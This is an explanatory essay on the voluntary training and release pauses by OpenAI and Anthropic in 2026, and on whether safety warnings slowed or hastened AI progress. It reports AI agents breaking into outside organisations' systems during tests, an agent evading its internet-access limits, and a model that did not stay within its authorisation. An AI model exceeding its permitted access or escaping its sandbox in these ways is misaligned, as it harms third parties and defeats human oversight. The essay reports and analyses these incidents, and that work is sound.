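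An official code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. The companies again judge the risks themselves, but the act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission could delay a release in Europe, but it could not directly stop a company from training the same model outside the EU. It is not known to have ordered a restriction yet, and no company has publicly blamed these rules for delaying a frontier model.

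European regulators had already shown that they could temporarily keep a chatbot off the market, though they did so over privacy. In spring 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. That June Google delayed launching its chatbot Bard in the EU for about a month because the Irish regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. In both cases people elsewhere could still use the chatbots, and the companies continued to train their next models.

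## The pauses of 2026

No government is publicly known to have held back a frontier model by the start of December 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic held back several of their own models that year, and each paused some of its training. Neither had agreed to do so in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause for six months, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short.

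There are three plausible explanations for the pauses. Warnings may finally have persuaded the companies. The companies may have been reacting to accidents in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations. Or they may have paused when it suited them commercially or politically. The explanations can overlap, and their relative importance differs from one pause to the next.

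| Period in 2026 | Company and what it held back | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | About four months | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Safety concerns after a break-in by its agents |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same concerns, and the hacking ability of its model Astra |
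| August | Anthropic: some hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident of its safeguards | Safety and security work |
| From late September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
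| From November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse |
| From November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days per model | The danger of AI building its own successors |

In every case the company itself made the decision and could have reversed it.

### Claude Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile but detailed account of Anthropic's year, reports that the company said the model was too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

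Amodei claimed in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, quotes him as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Part of the delay would have happened anyway, because companies normally test a finished model before releasing it. Anthropic told the public nothing about Mythos for the first two months. This was still the longest delay of the year with a known end.

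Anthropic made its decision about Mythos before anyone had disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, so the later incidents cannot explain it. The company had its own test results and a habit, formed by years of warnings, of testing for this kind of danger. It also had self-interested reasons to be careful. Criminal use of Mythos would have badly damaged its reputation, and a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the company that made it. But Anthropic could have earned money from Mythos in those months, and a company that thought only of sales would probably have released it sooner.

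Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but still used it. According to Fudan University's account of Anthropic's proposals, the company credited the model with a 52-fold speed-up in a test of optimising code, a skill useful for building the next model.

On 4 June Anthropic published an essay, "When AI builds itself", proposing that the leading laboratories find a way to slow down or pause together so that alignment research and institutions could catch up. The proposal had strict conditions, and Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since it applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches also noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before the essay appeared. No laboratory is known to have paused because of the proposal.

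### The break-ins and the August halts

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists the incidents that followed. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, during what it had intended as a closed test of hacking ability. Hundreds of agents took part. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had done something similar.

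The companies blamed several of these break-ins on mistakes in setting up the tests, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In late July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI began to restrict its own work in August. On the 7th it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company halted internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

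The timing suggests that the break-in mattered most. People had warned for years that a capable AI might get out of a test, and OpenAI had carried on training. It changed course within a month of learning what its agents had done. Earlier warnings affected how it responded, because OpenAI already had a safety framework to follow and did not have to write rules during a crisis. The company also had to reassure customers and politicians, and the halts did not keep its product from customers for long. It began supplying Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on the largest run.

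Anthropic's pause that month was narrower. On 31 August it said it had suspended some outside tests of hacking ability and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes what Anthropic later told investors about the incidents that led to the pause. Four of its models had entered real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error left a test connected to the internet. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. The sequence of events matches the stated reason for the pause. The pause also did not disrupt the company's commercial schedule, since it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

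In July, employees of the leading laboratories published their own appeal, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its effect is hard to separate from that of the break-ins, which became public the same month. No company has attributed a pause to the letter. The clearest sign of its influence is that the chief executives were soon talking about pacing too.

### A resignation, an essay and OpenAI's wider pause

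In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so the decision probably cost him a great deal of money. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column attacking Anthropic, Wilcox (2026) objects that the warning only looked spontaneous, since a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. The firm's involvement shows that someone wanted Coxon to reach a large audience, but it is weak evidence about whether he was sincere. Giving up the shares is better evidence that he was.

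Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, much as I. J. Good had imagined in 1965. He wrote that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and thought a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

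Amodei (2026) later summarised his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would match this commitment, and Musk agreed with the essay.

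Amodei may have started writing before Coxon resigned, and a few days between the two events do not show that one caused the other. The incidents are more clearly connected to what he wrote, because he used them as evidence. He had been warning about AI since 2016, but he could now cite actual events.

The essay had no visible effect on what the companies sold. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

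OpenAI did pause that month, but for a different reason. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of software tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its agents had done. Altman had endorsed pacing eight days before the training incident, but OpenAI had kept training its models.

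OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the pause differently. Altman and Brockman write that they stopped in September to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". They do not mention the incidents, so a reader who knew only this essay would think OpenAI had stopped out of foresight. They also do not say how long the pause lasted or what it cost.

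On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the best example from 2026 of a laboratory's own staff helping to hold back a finished model. Their warnings concerned one model and were backed by test results, and after the events of that summer their managers had good reason to take them seriously. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

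The next day President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It came too late to have caused the pauses of August and September, and no company has said that it delayed a model to comply. Trump did not want to slow AI down, and had dismissed Amodei's September appeal by saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

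### Anthropic postpones its next model

Anthropic's best-known pause first became public on 26 October, when the company filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Among the risks, it disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property. The company had postponed the start of a run, though some headlines said it had halted training.

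The company listed its shares on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest such sale on record. Most of the public learned of the delay on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that there was no credible concern that one had occurred. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he was prepared to extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January.

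He announced other measures at the same time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its programs for spotting misuse improved. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

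The most novel measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei called this an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait slows the loop that Good described and gives people time to study each model before it contributes to the next. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

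Warnings explain the 14-day wait better than they explain any other pause of 2026. No accident had involved a model building its successor. People had worried about that possibility for decades, and researchers outside the company had already proposed delays of this kind.

The reasons for the pretraining delay are more mixed. Amodei said there was no incident, meaning that no particular event had triggered the decision, and that may be true. But the company's own models had repeatedly gone where they were not allowed that summer, and this very likely affected the standard it set. Its published reasons also changed somewhat. Reports of the prospectus mention protection against theft, while Amodei gave alignment as a reason too. Preventing theft is a safety measure, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset, so an investor with no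 interest in AI safety could have approved of a delay for that purpose.

### Whether anyone outside can check the delay

Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin. The company set the schedule, changed it, and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone on X thought the company had missed a deadline and was presenting the delay as restraint.

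These suspicions are reasonable, but there is some evidence against them. Even Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that an employee would probably expose a false claim. Moving more than 100 people to other work is also expensive, and many of them would notice if it had not happened. None of this establishes that pretraining would have started in November without Anthropic's safety concerns. A company can spare its pretraining staff more easily when its next run is not ready.

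Outside evaluators might settle the matter, and Anthropic had begun to let some in. The testing organisation METR had people inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, which included the filing of the prospectus. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator with the same access could compare the old training schedule with the new one and examine how the company used each model during its 14 days, but Amodei did not say that anyone would do so.

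Critics also objected that the essay appeared 11 days after the listing. But Anthropic had decided on the delay before it sold its shares, and had told investors in the prospectus that measures of this kind could slow its progress and cost it revenue. That disclosure makes it less likely that the delay was meant to impress buyers. The timing gives more reason to question the motives for the essay, because Anthropic had described the postponement as a risk before the sale and only afterwards presented it as leadership.

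The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which gives no sign that investors expected the delay to hurt the company, but the rise may have had other causes. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* describes it as a rebound from a fall the week before, and according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding the company.

Politics explains the date of the essay at least as well as the share sale does. The Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a law on AI safety more likely. Congress was also negotiating three bills to tighten export controls, all of which Amodei endorsed. These events gave him good reason to publish then, even if he believed everything he wrote.

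### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, had been criticizing Anthropic's motives for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, collects his remarks. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Sacks argued that established companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, while start-ups may not be able to.

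In August 2026 David Sacks attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for their tests, that this would slow the country down badly, and that China would win. In September he added the simpler objection that companies that want to slow down do not need the government's permission. Bolt (2026) reports this objection with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

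Some of Anthropic's conduct supports Sacks. The rules in Amodei's second essay would burden a laboratory trying to reach the frontier as much as one that has just raised $81 billion. The company had also asked for less regulation in private than it later did in public. In October, Politico had reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which Tech Trenches compares with the essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. In the essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well as release, and states to remain free to go further. Anthropic had said two days after the leak that it would revise the part about state rules, so the essay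 may reflect a change of mind.

The draft bill only partly fits the charge. It would appeal to a company that wants to avoid 50 different sets of state rules, but it would do little to keep competitors out, because it almost never allows the government to stop a model.

The charge also explains Anthropic's requests for laws better than it explains its pause. Rules that bind everybody might protect Anthropic's lead, whereas postponing its own model gives some of that lead away. Even if the pause was meant to promote the law, Anthropic gave up a lot for it, and it also answered Sacks's September objection by slowing down without permission.

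Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf does not think the leading competitor should decide how fast everyone goes, even if its leader is sincere.

### What Altman and Brockman proposed

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman suggested testing whether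 people can still monitor what a model is doing.

They wanted to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If L is the model's average loss per word in nats, its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures.

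Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* sets out the weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that broke it. Amodei wanted the law to settle these questions, while Altman and Brockman relied on standards shared between companies.

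They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Their essay did not commit OpenAI to any new delay. Altman had helped found the company believing that nobody could stop AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints a post in which he conceded that wanting limits was "not a natural position" for him.

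### What the pauses left running

Google announced no general pause. One of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and from mid-October to 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models. In China, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Freedom Bunker cites a ranking that put the model just behind OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while pretraining of its next model was on hold. It let everyone use Fable but restricted Mythos to organisations it had vetted.

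Google's case also shows that a break-in does not automatically lead to a pause. On 18 September, only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, the company disclosed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. The incidents differed in scale, and Google may have stopped some work without announcing it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both published rules about dangerous models and had employees ready to object or resign. Years of warnings had helped create those conditions, which may explain why similar accidents had different consequences.

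Anthropic described a more ambitious plan to investors than to the public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, dangerous for any company to attempt. The two statements are compatible, because a company can automate much of its research and still keep people in charge. But a 14-day wait is a modest restraint on work that Anthropic considers essential to its business.

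### The critics who wanted a longer pause

Amodei still rejected a general pause. He wrote that stopping AI was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits would be great, and he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended this position with invented odds. In the reader's example, Amodei thinks there is about an 80% chance that things will go well if Anthropic gets to powerful AI first, and only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of catastrophe is terrible. The calculation assumes that a pause by Anthropic would change only who gets there first, whereas Williams and Freund had thought it might move others to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier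 Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that the safety practices it hopes they will copy are not good enough to make up for that.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's view that Anthropic had moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. He supported Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He was less impressed by the six-week delay, because research continues while pretraining is paused, and his group used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days. He thought the 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it as its models improved, and he wanted the legal version to be longer than 60 to 90 days.

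Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei was about how much time people need. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and seemed to think that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland thought it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China was much shorter than that, so he concluded the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wanted the United States to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race no matter what it was offered, he wanted the United States to resume the research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

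## Whether the warnings slowed or sped up AI overall

Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days. Nobody could spot a difference that small in a graph of AI progress. Much larger slowdowns or speedups could also go unnoticed, so a graph that keeps rising is weaker evidence of the warnings' effect than it seems.

### AI progress before and after the pause letter

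Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the score combines nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as programming and mathematics. The table lists some of the models that had the highest score when they came out.

| Release | Model | Developer | Score |
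|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |

The best score in Epoch's data rose by only 0.3 points in the year after the pause letter of March 2023, but the other laboratories' scores suggest that this was not the pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it was far ahead of its best rival, a Meta model with 109.7 points. Other laboratories worked hard to catch up. Google reached 114.7 in May 2023, and Anthropic reached 119.5 in July and 126.5 the following February. OpenAI itself took about a year to release anything better than GPT-4, but no evidence connects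 that to the letter.

Progress then sped up. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the institute warns that its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Models not trained to do this improved by only 6 points a year.

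Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, which two separate straight lines described better than any single trend. This is good evidence of an acceleration in 2024, but the data start in 2023, so they can't show whether anything changed in March of that year.

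METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks are all in software. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. According to an online commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, METR's 2026 update implies a doubling about every three and a half months. That is growth of about 10 times a year, compared with 3.3 times at the seven-month rate.

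Training compute for leading models has grown more steadily, by the usual estimates four- to fivefold a year since about 2010, although companies now seldom publish the figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

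METR cautioned that the benchmarks behind this number cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when the count includes models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who looks only at public models can therefore miss an acceleration inside a laboratory, and could also miss a pause.

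### Why the graphs cannot rule out an effect

None of these measures gives good evidence of a slowdown after March 2023. But the scores would have risen every year even if the warnings had slowed or sped up progress by 10% since 2010.

ChatGPT brought a great deal of money into AI just before the letter, and reasoning models arrived 18 months after it. Either could have hidden a modest slowdown caused by the letter. These changes could also explain the acceleration of 2024, so it is not evidence that the letter backfired.

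The index is also too imprecise to show a short delay clearly. In 2023 the best score was rising by about 8 points a year on average, so if every laboratory had paused for six months, as the letter asked, that would have held it back by about 4 points. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, a range more than twice that size.

### How much one laboratory's delay slows the frontier

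A delay is easier to estimate from how close the competitors are. Suppose the leading laboratory is g weeks ahead of its nearest rival and stops for d weeks. The next level of ability then arrives d weeks late if the leader still reaches it first, or g weeks late if the rival does, so the overall delay is the smaller of g and d.

A six-week pause by the leading laboratory delays the frontier of AI by two weeks if its closest rival is two weeks behind, and by the full six weeks if that rival is twelve weeks behind. A pause by a laboratory that is not in the lead does not delay the frontier.

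Mathur reports that Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. On those figures, a six-week delay by the leader would delay the most advanced AI by the full six weeks. Epoch AI's scores suggest a closer race. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by 0.8 points, which is less than three weeks of progress at 15 points a year and well within the margin of error. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, a little over four months after OpenAI passed that level in early March. However, developers may tune their models to do well on tests, and any of these companies may have had a better model it had not released.

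One real case is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. If Fable 5, the public model of the same class, is a fair guide to how good Mythos was overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro almost matched Mythos on 23 April, 8 to 12 weeks after the delay began, depending on the starting date in February. Anthropic's delay of about four months therefore set the public frontier back by two or three months, and Anthropic lost nearly all of its lead. The setback may have been longer for hacking ability, since Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Research inside Anthropic was delayed less because the company kept using the model.

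OpenAI had a much bigger lead in 2023. On Epoch's index, no other laboratory matched GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus appeared 50 weeks later. Almost any delay by OpenAI at that time would have delayed the best publicly available model by the same amount. The seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch may well have held back public access to better models more than any pause in 2026, though OpenAI spent part of that time on ordinary improvements. By 2026, when rivals were closer, one company's restraint had much less effect.

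The calculation treats a delay as a complete stop. Anthropic's was not, which is largely why Lifland's estimate was so low. The calculation also assumes that the leader makes up none of the lost time and that the rival keeps to its old schedule. In practice, a rival might relax, or might hurry because it sees a chance to win, and it may progress more slowly if it can no longer learn from the leader's latest model.

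The formula also assumes that only one laboratory stops. If its nearest rivals stop for six weeks too, progress at the frontier is delayed by six weeks, however close they were, unless a laboratory further back overtakes them all. This is the main argument for a joint pause.

At 15 index points a year, six weeks equals about 1.7 points. Points are a less reliable unit than weeks, however. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the size of each step depends on how statisticians built the scale.

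### How a delay compares with a new laboratory

People who worried about AI also helped to found laboratories. Suppose that founding one of them brought progress forward by two years, or 30 index points at the recent rate. To cancel that, laboratories would have to make about 17 six-week delays, one after another, with no rival close enough to reduce their effect.

Two years is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. Close rivals limit how much the founding of a laboratory can speed up AI, just as they limit how much a pause can slow it down. If another company would have built something like GPT-3 six months after OpenAI did, then OpenAI brought that model forward by six months at most. Someone who thinks OpenAI sped up AI a lot should therefore accept that its restraint could have slowed AI down too.

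A new laboratory can speed up the whole field for years by making all the others spend more, as OpenAI did when it competed with DeepMind for researchers. A six-week pause mostly moves one date, because it does not make competitors spend less. If the warnings made a large difference to the pace of AI before 2026, they probably sped it up, through the laboratories they helped to found.

### Landau-Taylor's charge that the warners hastened AI

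In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the people who fear AI most (called "doomers", usually dismissively) have done more than anyone to bring it about. He cites the early investors in DeepMind, the origins of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money and staff that the movement later supplied. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its then head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. From 2015 the movement invited the laboratories' leaders to speak and recruit at its conferences. Its leading figures began to criticise the laboratories publicly only in 2022.

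Landau-Taylor argues that this result was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement why they thought raising awareness would help, given that it might inspire people to build AI. He says both already knew the objection and found it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. If they convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, he argues, it will fund AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century.

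Landau-Taylor's case is strongest where a particular person or payment came when few others would have helped, as with DeepMind in 2010. It is weaker for later years, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon have spent so much on AI, for commercial reasons, that $30 million is negligible by comparison. He also doesn't estimate how long the same progress would have taken without the people he blames, though his charge depends on it. He thinks there is no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, which implies that these people have sped up the development of useful software more than they have brought catastrophe closer.

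Some safety researchers share part of his view. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them from March 2023 to February 2024. Asked what mistakes their field had made, several said it had supported the leading companies and so encouraged a race. Others said the mistake was campaigning for an unhelpful pause. The interviewer warned that the sample was small and not representative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called.

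Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tells much the same history and draws a different lesson. He agrees that people worried about AI founded the best laboratories. But he argues that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt those that respond to shame. He asks whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, dates he admits are invented. His point is that if the leader is delayed by more than its lead, another developer decides how carefully to build superintelligence. In his example, the world gains four years if Facebook builds it instead of OpenAI, and whether that is a good trade depends on what safety researchers could do in that time.

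### Cowen's claim that the safety movement died

The economist Tyler Cowen declared in a Bloomberg column, reprinted by The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), that the AI safety movement had died that May. He thought it had peaked with the pause letter, which he said "got nowhere". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all just released better models. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, had published a plan for AI policy with a lot of federal money for research and much concern about staying ahead of China. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had since published a model in which AI adds only modestly to the world economy.

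One could go further than Cowen did and argue that the warnings did not slow AI and hardly sped it up. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar long before anyone founded an institute to study them, and ChatGPT would have alarmed politicians even if no letter had followed. Companies also have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions. AI's acceleration in the two years after the column fits this argument, but it fits equally well with the view that the warnings sped AI up.

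Some of Cowen's evidence is poor. He cited record stock prices as a sign that the end of the world was not near, but an investor who correctly predicts human extinction cannot collect on the bet, so prices may not reflect that risk well. He also called the hundreds of AI bills in American states the biggest obstacle to development. If he was right, the people who persuaded legislators to write some of them had more influence than the word "died" implies. California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months later, and the pauses of 2026 also suggest that the movement was still alive.

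Cowen's view of the pace of AI is better supported than his view of the movement's health. No law or campaign is known to have slowed frontier AI development by the time he wrote. He proposed building AI systems, letting people use them and fixing the problems as they appear, as people did with the printing press. That works well if the early problems are small enough to survive, which the people he was criticising doubt.

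### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei judges the warnings more by their effect on how AI is built than on when it arrives. In his second essay on pacing, he writes that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He thinks a careful company can improve the choices of all the others, a process he calls the Race to the Top.

When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, for example, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. Amodei thinks a company can influence its competitors this way even when it is behind them, but has more influence when it is ahead. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but believes Anthropic's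 record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes.

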